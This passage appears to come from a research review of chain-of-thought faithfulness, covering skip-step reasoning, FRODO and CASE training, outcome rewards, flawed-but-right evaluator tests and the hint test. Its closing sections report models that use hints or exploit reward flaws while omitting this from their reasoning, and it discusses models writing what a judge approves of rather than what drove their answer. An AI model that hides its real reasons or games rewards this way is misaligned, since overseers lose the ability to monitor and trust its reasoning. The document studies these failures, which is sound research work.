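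Longer training also encouraged models to skip steps. With noise in 1% of the questions and 10% of the steps, a model first learned to reason step by step and later switched to skip-step reasoning. Between these two stages, it spread its prediction almost evenly over all 97 numbers whenever the question and the step disagreed. Wang, Alazali and Zhong call this implicit self-verification, since the model must have compared the two. With noise in 10% of the questions and 1% of the steps, the model never reached skip-step reasoning.

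They also argue that shortcuts in the question encourage models to skip steps, and compare these shortcuts to cues such as a professor's opinion. Their evidence comes from problems of the form (a − b) × c → d × c → o, where the answer is easy to guess for certain values of c. But if c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is, so even a model that follows every step would keep its answer when d changes. In those cases, the test can't distinguish a model that follows the steps from one that skips them.

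These models are tiny, their chains of thought have only one step, and the study doesn't include the reinforcement learning that developers use for reasoning models. Still, the results fit the earlier finding that GPT-4 needed its written steps for long multiplication but not for addition, which is easier to do without them.

### Training one module to write and another to answer

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train models so that their answers depend on their written reasoning. They define faithfulness as how reliably a model uses its reasoning steps to reach a correct answer, which combines the causal sense of the word with accuracy.

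The researchers first measured the problem in existing models. They altered a question, obtained a chain of thought for the altered version, and gave a model that chain with the original question. For example, they changed a question about whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan to ask about Neptune instead. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given these counterfactual chains. On math problems, it tended to treat the substituted steps as wrong and continue with correct ones. This lowers its score for dependence on the written reasoning, though most users would want a model to correct such errors.

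FRODO fine-tunes two small language models. One writes the reasoning, and the other reads the question and the reasoning and answers. To train the writer, the researchers had GPT-3 produce a correct reasoning chain and an incorrect one for each question. The incorrect chain was either irrelevant or counterfactual (leading to a different answer). They then trained the writer on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred text more likely and the other less likely. This part of the training is meant to teach the writer to produce sound reasoning, but it doesn't make the answer depend on that reasoning.

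The answering module has to learn to depend on the written reasoning, so it trains on both correct and counterfactual chains. Suppose the question is whether a pear would sink in water. The module learns to answer no after a chain that describes pears as less dense than water, and yes after a counterfactual chain that describes them as denser. A module that used only the question could not get both right. Another term in the training objective pushes the correct answer to score higher, by a set margin, with the correct chain than with the counterfactual one.

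On four question-answering datasets, T5-large (770 million parameters) was 4.7 to 5.7 points more accurate with FRODO than with ordinary fine-tuning on chains. The gains were 2.1 to 8.8 points for LLaMA-2-7B and 1.4 to 7.4 for Mistral-7B. FRODO modestly increased the answer's dependence on the chain. With a 3-billion-parameter T5, a counterfactual chain lowered accuracy on StrategyQA by 39.9 points after FRODO training and by 32.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. On QuaRel, a set of questions about qualitative relationships, the drops were 31.2 and 29.2 points.

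FRODO's answering module can still see the question, so it may be able to answer without using the written reasoning. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applied FRODO's method to Qwen3-8B and tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Counterfactual chains changed 98.6% of the trained model's answers. Replacing the chain with a row of dots changed only 7.4%, compared with 47.0% for the original model. The trained model followed chains that contradicted the question, but it seldom needed a chain to reach its original answer.

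### Blocking the view of the question

Wang, Yao and colleagues train a single model and also restrict what it can use while it writes the answer. They call a process faithful if the question influences the answer only through the chain of thought. With z for the question, x for the chain and y for the answer, this means

p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) · p(y | x).

In an ordinary language model, the last factor is p(y | z, x) because the question is still in context. This is the chain structure from the earlier causal graph, so it also lets a hint affect the answer through the chain without being mentioned.

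A transformer stores vectors for each word at every layer and uses attention to draw on them when it writes later words. CASE lets the model write its chain normally, then prevents the answer from attending to the question. For every answer position i and question position j, it sets the attention score Aᵢⱼ to −∞, which gives the question a weight of zero.

But the model computed the vectors for the chain's words while it could still attend to the question. The vectors stored for "13 cm" may therefore carry traces of the hint "I think the answer is B", although the words do not. The mathematical guarantee is correspondingly limited. If h stands for the stored states, the mask ensures that

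p(y | z, h) = p(y | h),

whereas the definition asks for an answer that depends only on the visible text x. Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge the gap and count information in the stored states as having passed through the chain. A reader of the chain can't see that information, however, so this is a bypass. Pipelines that run each module as a separate call avoid it.

The training uses four sets of examples, which the triangle problem can illustrate.

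| Set | Question | Chain | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Triangle problem | Correct, ends in 30 | B |
| Counterfactual chain | Triangle problem | Faulty, ends in 32 | C |
| Biased question | Triangle problem plus "An MIT professor believes the answer is C." | Correct, ends in 30 | B |
| Empty question | Answer options only | Correct, ends in 30 | B |

Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the chains. The training minimizes the sum of these terms, each averaged over its set:

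−log p(x | z) − log p(y | z, x) − log p(y′ | z, x′) − log p(y | z′, x) − log p(y | ∅, x)

The first two terms come from the standard set. The others follow the order of the table. A prime marks anything altered, and ∅ marks the missing question. The model learns to write chains only from the standard set. It learns just the answer from the other three, so it doesn't learn to produce faulty reasoning.

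The researchers support this objective with bounds on mutual information, a measure of how much information one variable gives about another. The idea is clearest in the counterfactual set, where the same question appears with two different answers, so a model that ignores the chain can't predict both well. But the bounds describe the training data, and training doesn't change how much information the chains in that data give about the answers. The bounds explain why a model would learn to infer answers from chains it is given, but they don't show that it relies on the chains it writes itself.

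CASE had the highest combined faithfulness score in all 12 pairings of three models with four benchmarks, on average 37% above the best competing method. Its average accuracy was 74.9%, about the same as the best competitor's in each pairing. Most of the gain may come from the mask. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, and its last three columns show how many answers changed after each intervention. A faithful model should have high figures in the first two of these columns and a low figure in the third.

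| Version | Accuracy | Chain replaced by dots | Counterfactual chain | Counterfactual question, same chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.2% | 13.6% | 97.2% | 32.4% |
| Training only | 88.8% | 14.0% | 99.8% | 18.8% |
| Mask only | 84.4% | 56.0% | 97.8% | 2.8% |
| Both | 86.8% | 62.4% | 98.4% | 0.8% |

Training made the model more accurate and less sensitive to the question, but it hardly affected whether the model depended on the chain. The mask also complicates the claim that the faithfulness carries over to new datasets. On ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, the original model scored 0.165, CASE scored 0.614 after training on StrategyQA, and the mask without training scored 0.627.

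The results on StrategyQA itself are harder to interpret. After CASE, replacing Qwen3-8B's chains with dots changed 99.8% of its answers. A model that guessed between true and false would keep its answer about half the time, so many of the changed answers were probably not valid. Two of the three models also became more sensitive to the question. For Llama-3.1-8B, a counterfactual question with the same chain changed 48.0% of answers, up from 38.2%.

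For these true-or-false questions, the researchers mask only 80% of the question, because otherwise the model may not know which statement to judge. When they masked all of it, a counterfactual question changed 65.0% of the answers. Either the stored states carried the new question to the answer, or the answers had become erratic. Wang, Yao and colleagues favor the second explanation, writing that the model struggles to stick to the right decision when too much of the question is masked.

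They also tried removing the question and having the trained model answer from the text of the chain and the answer options. This closes the stored-state bypass, and accuracy was only 0.6 points lower than with the mask on ARC-Easy and 1.2 points lower on ARC-Challenge. On ARC-Easy, though, the combined faithfulness score was 0.374, compared with 0.646 with the mask, and 20.2% of answers still changed when the question was made counterfactual. The model never receives the question, so some of these changes must come from something else, perhaps the answer options or random variation. The combined score therefore doesn't reliably show whether a bypass is open.

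### What rewarding correct answers does to the chain

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and rewards the model if it is correct, regardless of the written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to test whether this training still makes the written reasoning matter to the answer.

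Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) captures how much the model's answer depends on its chain. The researchers cut the chain off after each token (a word or part of a word) and record the probability pₖ that the model would give its eventual answer after k tokens. They compare this with the probability after all T tokens:

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the model already gives B a probability near 1 before the hypotenuse appears in its reasoning, CIR is close to zero.

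Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether the chain is enough for someone else to work out the answer. GPT-4o-mini receives the chain with the answer deleted, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if it reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Because GPT-4o-mini is prompted to follow the steps exactly and add nothing of its own, an unsound chain can still score 1.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. On 18, CIR ended below 0.1, which means the model had more or less settled on its answer before it wrote the chain. In tasks that involved rotating and cropping a grid of numbers, some chains shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids. When a Llama model of similar size was trained on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, its chain became the words "reasoning process here", copied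 from the prompt's template.

A plausible cause is that the model could learn these tasks without reasoning. To check, Yu and colleagues trained more copies of it to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the copies that wrote a chain were on average 5.3 points less accurate than those that answered immediately. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. This resembles skip-step reasoning in a more realistic setting, since the model earns no extra reward for using a chain it doesn't need.

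CIR and SR rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. That figure isn't a firm boundary, because both also rose on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 on those problems, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well

Showing the model good chains before reinforcement learning was one remedy that worked. Yu and colleagues chose eight kinds of puzzle on which both measures had been close to zero, and fine-tuned the model on chains written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without training it on the answers. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and below 0.1 without any examples. Even two or eight examples brought SR to almost 0.5. With larger numbers of examples, final accuracy also rose, from about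 30% to between 50% and 63%.

The other remedy needs no expert chains. It adds CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer, so that the total is, for example,

r = r_answer + β · CIR.

Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. These rewards did not help the model learn puzzles it could hardly solve to begin with.

A model trained on a measure may learn to exploit it. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its chain, so the researchers also scored the chains after deleting any paraphrase of the question, and the improvement remained. A model could also score well on CIR by staying undecided until it writes the answer at the end of the chain. SR rose too, which is evidence against this, because SR excludes the stated answer.

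Neither reward requires the model to mention a hint. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) comes closer by rewarding chains of thought that help a second model predict how the original model would answer altered questions. If a chain leaves out the hint that decided the answer, it gives the second model no sign that removing the hint would change the answer. The method did better than prompting, and it made a monitor for such influences 35 points more accurate. Predictions improved by only 2 points on general changes to the question, and the gains didn't extend to cues against an answer.

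*Deliberative Credit Assignment* proposes using a reviewer model during training to decide which reasoning steps to reward. The reviewer reads the chain of thought, but not the model's internal states, and marks the steps that contributed to the solution. Training then either rewards only those steps or uses an edited chain that replaces the useless steps with a short explanation of why to skip them. The argument is that a reviewer can assign credit accurately only if the chain is faithful, so models that reason faithfully should learn faster. The proposal is theoretical, with experiments planned but no results.

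The size of the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, which limits what a model could gain by fooling the reviewer. This limit doesn't help when a model takes a correct answer from a hint and then justifies it, because the reviewer would credit steps that played no part in reaching the answer.

Rewarding reasoning for how it looks to a judge can make it less informative, because a model can earn the reward by writing what the judge approves of and leaving out what it actually used to reach its answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that badly specified rewards for individual steps are easier to exploit than rewards for final answers.

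Paul and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback discourages faithful reasoning. On the GSM8K word problems, a counterfactual chain lowered LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy by 27.5 points. The chat version, which was trained on human feedback, lost only 1.4 points. But ChatGPT, which was also trained on human feedback, lost 57.8 points on the same test, so the feedback alone can't explain the difference between the two LLaMA models.

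## Checking whether the evaluator judges reasoning or only answers

An evaluator that can see the question may solve the problem itself and compare answers, without judging the chain of reasoning. Most test cases don't reveal this because the reasoning and the answer are usually either both right or both wrong, so an evaluator that only compares answers still gets most verdicts right.

A solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning tests whether an evaluator checks the reasoning or only the answer. The triangle problem allows such a solution because the triangle's area is 5 × 12 / 2 = 30 cm² and its perimeter is 30 cm. A reasoner could compute the area, report it as the perimeter and be right by coincidence. An evaluator that checks the steps should reject this solution, while one that checks only the answer will accept it. The test also needs flawed solutions with wrong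 answers, for comparison, and sound solutions, so that an evaluator that rejects everything doesn't get a perfect score.

### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, ran this trial on nine reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1 to GPT 6 Astra. They started with correct solutions to school word problems and harder competition problems, and made 1,001 flawed solutions that kept the right answer.

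| Flaw | How the researchers made it | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Deleted a fact from the question that the solution still uses | 258 |
| Shuffled reasoning | Put the steps in random order | 259 |
| Missing reasoning | Deleted an essential step | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | Had Gemini 3 Flash assert the answer in academic language without deriving it | 256 |

The controls were 861 sound solutions with right answers and 861 flawed solutions with wrong answers. The models graded every solution from 0 to 3, where 3 meant flawless. A grade counted as correct if it was 3 for a sound solution or below 3 for a flawed one. The models also solved the original problems.

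All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems, accepted at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and rejected at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. But o1 rejected only 25.2% of the flawed solutions with right answers, and GPT 5 only 51.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 78.9%, and Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%. The researchers call the difference between solving problems and grading flawed solutions with right answers the production-evaluation gap, which was as large as 73 points.

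The models caught most of the circular solutions, but many did poorly on solutions with shuffled steps, and all did poorly on those with missing steps. The grading instructions included an example of a shuffled solution that deserved only 1 point, so accepting one went against them. They had no example of a solution with a missing step, and graders can reasonably disagree about how much a solution may skip. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives 25 miles as the distance between the stops. DeepSeek-R1 detected that the solution never used the 15 miles, but attributed this to the student subtracting them mentally and gave full marks, as some teachers would.

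Sun, Yeo and colleagues gave 195 people in the United States an easier version of the trial, using only the school word problems. The participants solved 80.8% of the problems and gave correct verdicts on 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers, a gap of 6.3 points. They were close to chance when the flaw was a missing step. Their small gap does not show that people are better evaluators than the best models. It is small partly because they solved fewer problems than the models did, and the models' totals also include the competition problems, whose solutions the models graded less accurately.

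Gemini 3 Flash wrote the solutions in the wrong-answer control, so the models might have recognized its style. To test this, the researchers had it write 240 more in the style of the original solutions, and the five models they retested still caught between 88.8% and 99.6% of them. The control's flaws also include arithmetic mistakes and misread problems, which may be easier to spot than a missing step regardless of whether the final answer is correct.

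### How evaluators come to accept flawed steps

To find out what went wrong, Sun, Yeo and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify the reasoning that the evaluators wrote while grading. They describe two patterns. In independent solving, the evaluator solves the problem itself and then looks for its own answer in the solution. In the other pattern, it accepts flawed steps once the answer looks right, either because it misses the flaw (blind endorsement) or because it notices something odd and invents an excuse for it (forced rationalization). Forced rationalization largely disappeared when the answer was wrong.

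GPT-5.4 showed the first habit when it graded a shuffled solution to a problem about how many hours someone spent watching a show. It confirmed the final answer of 19 hours, recomputed every value and called the order of the steps only "not ideal". DeepSeek-R1's excuse for the cyclist solution is an example of rationalization.

In a less clear example, GPT 6 Astra gave full marks to a circular solution to a problem about 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cited an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and declared that there were 20 trucks. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified the verdict as rationalization because Astra had credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. But the solution did say in words that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles, so it stated a condition that 20 satisfies, though it never derived the 20.

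The classifications should be treated with caution for other reasons too. The researchers note that an evaluator's written reasoning may be unfaithful, and that they had only summaries of it for some closed models. They also classified 100 examples by hand and agreed with Claude Haiku 5.5 on 74% of the labels (73% for how the evaluator worked and 75% for how it treated the flaw). Chance alone would produce about 51% agreement on how the evaluator worked, since that label had only two options. Claude Haiku 5.5 also overcounted independent solving, assigning that label to 47 of the 100 examples, compared with 38 in the hand classification. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it counted glossing over the student's steps as independent solving.

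A more direct test is to change the answer and leave the reasoning alone. The researchers did this with four open models, using flawed solutions that each model had accepted, and found that the verdicts depended on the answer. When they raised the final answer by one, the models changed their verdict to "incorrect" in 50.5% to 87.3% of cases. They got similar results when they kept the text the same and replaced only the internal vectors for the answer with those from the altered version.

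But the change also gave the evaluators a new mistake to find. In one case, GPT-oss-20B first accepted a circular simplification of an algebraic expression. It then rejected the altered version because 21a⁵ had become 22a⁵, but didn't mention the missing derivation. The high rates therefore don't show that the models would have caught the original flaws without the right answer present. Removing the answer would be a better test, because it would eliminate the answer's influence without adding a mistake.

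It is also unclear whether the models fail to detect the flaws or detect them and accept them anyway. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to recognize flawed solutions. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was 89% accurate on solutions the model had graded correctly, but worse than chance on flawed solutions it had accepted. Adding such solutions to the probe's training data raised its accuracy only to about chance. In a separate analysis by type of flaw, however, the probe was 84.0% accurate on shuffled solutions, while the model caught only 22.8% of them. The two results are hard to reconcile, because the model had accepted most of the shuffled solutions.

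### Locating errors and noticing omissions

An evaluator can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. Detecting this requires knowing where the flaw is. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) inserted flaws at known places in 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had already marked every step as correct and useful. Mittal and Arike describe their tests as measuring faithfulness, but the tests measure the soundness and completeness of the written reasoning, not what produced the answer.

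To plant an error, they had a language model rewrite one step from the middle of a solution so that it no longer followed from the step before. For example, "add 19x" might become "subtract 19x". They left the other steps unchanged. In the first task, the evaluator received the text up to and including the altered step and judged whether that step followed. In the second, it received the whole solution and had to locate the error, if there was one. They repeated both tasks with the original solutions to measure false alarms.

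| Evaluator | Single step: errors caught | Single step: false alarms | Whole chain: errors noticed | Whole chain: errors located exactly | Whole chain: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The evaluators noticed errors in whole chains 26 to 33 points more often than they located them. False alarms may explain the gap, since an evaluator that objects to about half of all sound chains will often object to a flawed one even without finding the planted error. When the evaluators chose the wrong step, they tended to choose one too early, perhaps because they stopped at the first that looked suspicious.

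The steps where o4-mini missed errors also had fewer mathematical symbols, on average, than the steps where it caught them. This is a concern for reasoning outside mathematics, where an evaluator has few symbols to check.

In the third task, on omissions, Mittal and Arike deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps of each solution and asked the evaluators to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. The evaluators' ratings fell less than the reference ratings as more steps were deleted. Between 10% and 70% deletion, their averages went from 3.75–3.90 to 2.91–3.29, while the reference went from 3.47 to 2.17. The evaluators' ratings were also a poor guide to which solutions were more complete, since their correlations with the reference were at most 0.33.

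GPT-4.1, one of the evaluators under test, also produced the reference ratings, after seeing the full solution and the deleted steps. Without human ratings, the exact amount of inflation is uncertain. Still, the result fits the grading trial, in which both models and people overlooked missing steps. This is likely because a capable reader fills the gap without noticing it. In a split pipeline, the evaluator has then supplied reasoning the reasoner never gave.

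These three evaluators date from 2025 or earlier, and each task used a single prompt, so newer models or better instructions might improve the results.

### When a model evaluates its own work

Many pipelines use one model as both reasoner and evaluator. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether a model applies a concept the same way in both roles. They asked each of ten models to write something that met a condition, then asked the same model whether the text met it. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then fail to choose that option when answering the question. The tests covered 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions.

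They correct the rate of agreement for chance:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

A score of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.58 means the model agreed with itself 79% of the time.

In a test similar to the grading trial, the model writes a right answer with a deliberately wrong reason, then judges what it wrote. Average agreement was 0.58, compared with 0.79 when the answer was also wrong. The models differed greatly, with GPT-4o at 1.00 and GPT-5 at −0.05. When the model had deliberately given an incomplete reason, agreement averaged −0.08, which is no better than chance. A low score doesn't show whether the model failed as writer or as judge, because it may have written a reason that was not wrong or incomplete.

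High agreement isn't necessarily good either. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the agreement scores with how often each model repeated known, physician-confirmed mistakes in clinical cases. Models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of these mistakes, even after they accounted for each model's accuracy on medical exam questions. This makes sense if a model uses the same mistaken idea to write an answer and to check it.

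The evidence for the link is modest. It comes from differences among only ten models (p = 0.036), and within a single model, agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). The link also weakened considerably without the test on incomplete reasons. Some models may tend to say yes, which would raise their agreement without consistent use of concepts.

### Comparing a chain with a damaged copy

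A model may also favor its own reasoning because of features unrelated to soundness, such as familiar wording. In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) try to remove this bias with an instrumental variable, a statistical tool for estimating an effect when a hidden factor distorts the comparison.

Suppose a school wants to know whether tutoring raises grades. Motivated students sign up more often and would get better grades anyway, so comparing tutored students with the rest is misleading. If the school gives out free tutoring by lottery, it can use the lottery as the instrument and compare winners with losers instead. If winning raises average grades by 2 points and the share of students who get tutoring by 40 percentage points, the estimated effect of tutoring is 2 / 0.4 = 5 points. The estimate is valid only if the lottery changes who gets tutoring, is unrelated to motivation and affects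 grades only through tutoring.

In FACT-E, planted errors play the part of the lottery. The method splits a chain after one of its steps and keeps the first part. A model then rewrites the rest with a specified kind of error, such as a wrong operation, a swapped concept or a contradiction. In the triangle example, both versions might begin by finding the hypotenuse of 13 cm. The original continues with 5 + 12 + 13 = 30, and the damaged copy with 5 + 12 − 13 = 4. The evaluator picks the better continuation. For a chain of L steps and a set of K kinds of error, the score is

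F = (comparisons that the original wins) / (K × (L − 1)).

Sun, Zuo and colleagues call F faithfulness, but they define it by the logical connections between steps and the correctness of each step's content, so it measures soundness. If the original continuation is already flawed, damaging it should make less difference, so the original should beat the damaged version less often. A preference for the model's own style should help both versions equally and cancel out. The method multiplies F by a second score, C, which measures how confident the model is that the chain leads to the correct answer.

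The first condition for an instrument is plausible here, since planting an error changes the continuation. The second is less certain because the researchers choose the kind of error but the model writes the damaged copy, so its biases can affect how convincing the copy is. The bias also cancels only if the model wrote both versions. In one experiment it wrote only the damaged copies, and the original chains came from a benchmark.

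The third condition, that a planted error affects the verdict only by making the continuation less sound, fails most clearly. The error can also make the text less fluent, and the prompt asks for the more "logical, coherent, and fluent" continuation. FACT-E's causal graph includes an arrow from the planted error directly to the evaluator's assessment. The error will usually change the final answer too, so an evaluator that has solved the triangle problem can choose the version that ends in 30 without comparing any steps, which the method needs to rule out. A damaged copy that also ended in 30, such as one that computes the area, would prevent this.

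FACT-E also doesn't calculate an instrumental-variable estimate. In the tutoring example, calculating that estimate meant dividing by the lottery's effect on tutoring, whereas F is the share of comparisons that the original wins. The method is more accurately described as a controlled comparison, which can still reduce bias that affects both versions equally.

The researchers used the combined score to choose among several chains for the same question. On a set of competition problems, GPT-4o-mini reached 86.6% accuracy this way, against 82.8% for a majority vote over three answers and 78.7% for ordinary chain of thought. Across four models and three benchmarks, the full version of FACT-E came first or second in 8 of 12 comparisons. Some of its leads were negligible. With DeepSeek-V3 on the same problems, it scored 94.81%, against 94.80% for the best competing method.

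The chosen chains also worked well as examples in a prompt. With five of them, GPT-3.5 answered 63.4% of a set of commonsense questions correctly, compared with 49.6% with ordinary examples and 55.6% with the best competing method.

These experiments measure whether the final answers were right, so they are indirect evidence that FACT-E recognizes sound reasoning. Another problem is that the prompt for C has a slot for the "ground truth" answer. If the researchers filled this slot with the correct answer when they selected chains, the prompt gave the evaluator the answer, and the gains in accuracy would be inflated. A few individual cases provide more direct evidence. For instance, FACT-E gave only 0.596 to a chain that correctly evaluated a power of 1 but included an irrelevant rule about raising numbers to the power of 0. Running the method on the flawed solutions with right answers would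 be a stronger test.

### Choosing the evaluator and what it sees

Using a different model as the evaluator should help if the main problem is that models favor their own work. But in the grading trial, the evaluators accepted many flawed solutions even though they were mostly judging altered benchmark solutions they had not written. A second model therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. Sun, Zuo and colleagues add that different models can share biases or defer to one another, creating a false consensus, though they don't test this.

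The best evidence for using several models comes from C2-Faith. Few of the planted errors were missed by all three evaluators, and Mittal and Arike suggest that combining them could raise detection above 98%. However, if one objection were enough to reject a step, the combination would reject at least 29.6% of sound steps, because DeepSeek-V3.1 alone rejects that many. None of these experiments compares self-evaluation with evaluation by another model of similar ability. But the choice of model matters, since Claude Fable 5 caught more than three times as many of the flawed solutions with right answers as o1 did.

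The evidence for hiding the answer from the evaluator is also indirect. Sun, Yeo and colleagues found that changing the answer often changed the verdict, but they never removed the answer. Even with the answer hidden, an evaluator that sees the question can still work it out and use it to excuse flawed steps. Hiding the answer would also make the evaluator miss an error in the final line, such as 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, unless a separate check compared the answer with the chain of reasoning.

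Their results for process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution, suggest that hiding the answer would not be enough. One such model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, rejected 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers. It scores each step from the text up to that point, so it had no access to the final answer when it scored the earlier steps.

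The researchers suspect that the training labels are partly responsible. Developers often produce these labels by having a model continue from a step several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can correct a flawed step and still reach the right answer, so the flawed step receives a good label.

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) gives more direct evidence on whether to judge the whole chain or one step at a time. It compares the two on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error, if any. In the step-by-step version, a separate call judges each step, seeing only the question and the steps so far. The solutions average 7.56 steps, so this takes about as much compute as judging the whole chain eight times and taking a majority vote. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which penalize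 missed errors, errors placed at the wrong step, and false alarms.

| Evaluator | Whole chain, once | Whole chain, eight votes | Each step separately | Each step, eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

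Judging the steps separately beat voting on the whole chain for all four models with similar compute, though the difference was under a point for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The advantage was less consistent on the GSM8K problems, which were the easiest. On these, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 88.0 with voting and 81.7 when judging steps separately. Combining the two methods had the best average score, but it takes about 60 calls per solution.

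False alarms can accumulate when an evaluator judges many steps. In C2-Faith, o4-mini objected to 10.4% of sound steps. If it made these errors independently, it would reject about 76% of sound chains with 13 steps, the median length of those solutions. It rejected 40.4% of sound chains when it judged each one as a whole. The ProcessBench scores suggest that false alarms don't necessarily cancel out the benefit of step-by-step evaluation, but anyone using it should measure the false alarm rate on complete sound chains.

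Omissions are harder to catch this way because there may be no faulty step to reject. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 91% of the circular solutions but only 49% of those with a missing step. One possible remedy is to judge both the steps and the solution as a whole. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* does this by averaging the two scores:

s = 0.5 × s_whole + 0.5 × s_steps.

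One experiment gave two kinds of evaluator the same computing budget. Reasoning models chose among 8 candidate solutions, and evaluators that score without written reasoning chose among 64. The reasoning models did better by 4.3 to 6.6 points. The experiment measured how well the evaluators improved problem-solving, so it does not show whether the average catches missing steps.

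## Testing explanations by changing the question

Even an evaluator that catches every flawed step can't determine whether the steps produced the answer. In the triangle example, the answer changed when the hint did, which was the evidence that the hint influenced it. The hint test does this systematically. A researcher adds a cue to the question and, if the cue changes the model's answer, checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the cue's influence.

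### How the hint test works

The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint that favors a different option. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the change. The researcher keeps only these cases, because a model that ignored the hint has nothing to disclose. The disclosure rate is the share of these cases in which the model attributes its answer to the hint in its chain of thought.

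Some answers would have moved anyway, because models often answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each. With the hint, 200 answers move to the hinted option, and 60 move to one of the two options that are neither the original answer nor the hinted one. Those two options gained about 30 answers each by chance, so the hinted option probably gained about 30 by chance as well. That leaves 170 moves due to the hint. If 51 chains credit it, the disclosure rate is 51 / 170 = 30%, compared with 25.5% without the correction. For questions with n options,

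disclosure rate = c / (h − o / (n − 2)),

where h answers moved to the hinted option, o moved to other options, and c chains credit the hint.

The correction assumes that random changes of answer are spread evenly across the other options, but a model is more likely to guess a tempting wrong answer than an absurd one. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, warns in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that the correction used by the AI company Anthropic may not account for guessing in every case. METR avoided the problem by using math questions that had whole-number answers and that the model had failed all ten times it tried them. If the model then got one right when given a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

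The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to difficult reasoning tasks. Some prompts attributed an answer to an authority, and others had a pattern in where the correct option appeared. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought rarely mentioned them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this design as holding the chain roughly constant while varying the biasing feature. If the answers still differ, the chain can't be their only cause.

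### Anthropic's study of reasoning models

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used questions from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), with six types of hint. In one, a professor favored an option, and in another, the model had supposedly chosen that option before. The others marked the option with a visual pattern, listed it as the answer in the question's metadata, included grading code that accepted only that option, or presented it as an answer obtained through unauthorized access.

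*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet credited it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that credited it, so a lack of space probably doesn't explain the omissions.

The researchers also tested whether training that rewards only correct answers would make the models disclose their use of hints more often. Disclosure improved modestly and then leveled off. In another experiment, they studied reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Reinforcement learning made the model exploit hints in this way more often, but it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This is unsurprising, because a model rewarded for its answer gains nothing by mentioning the hint.

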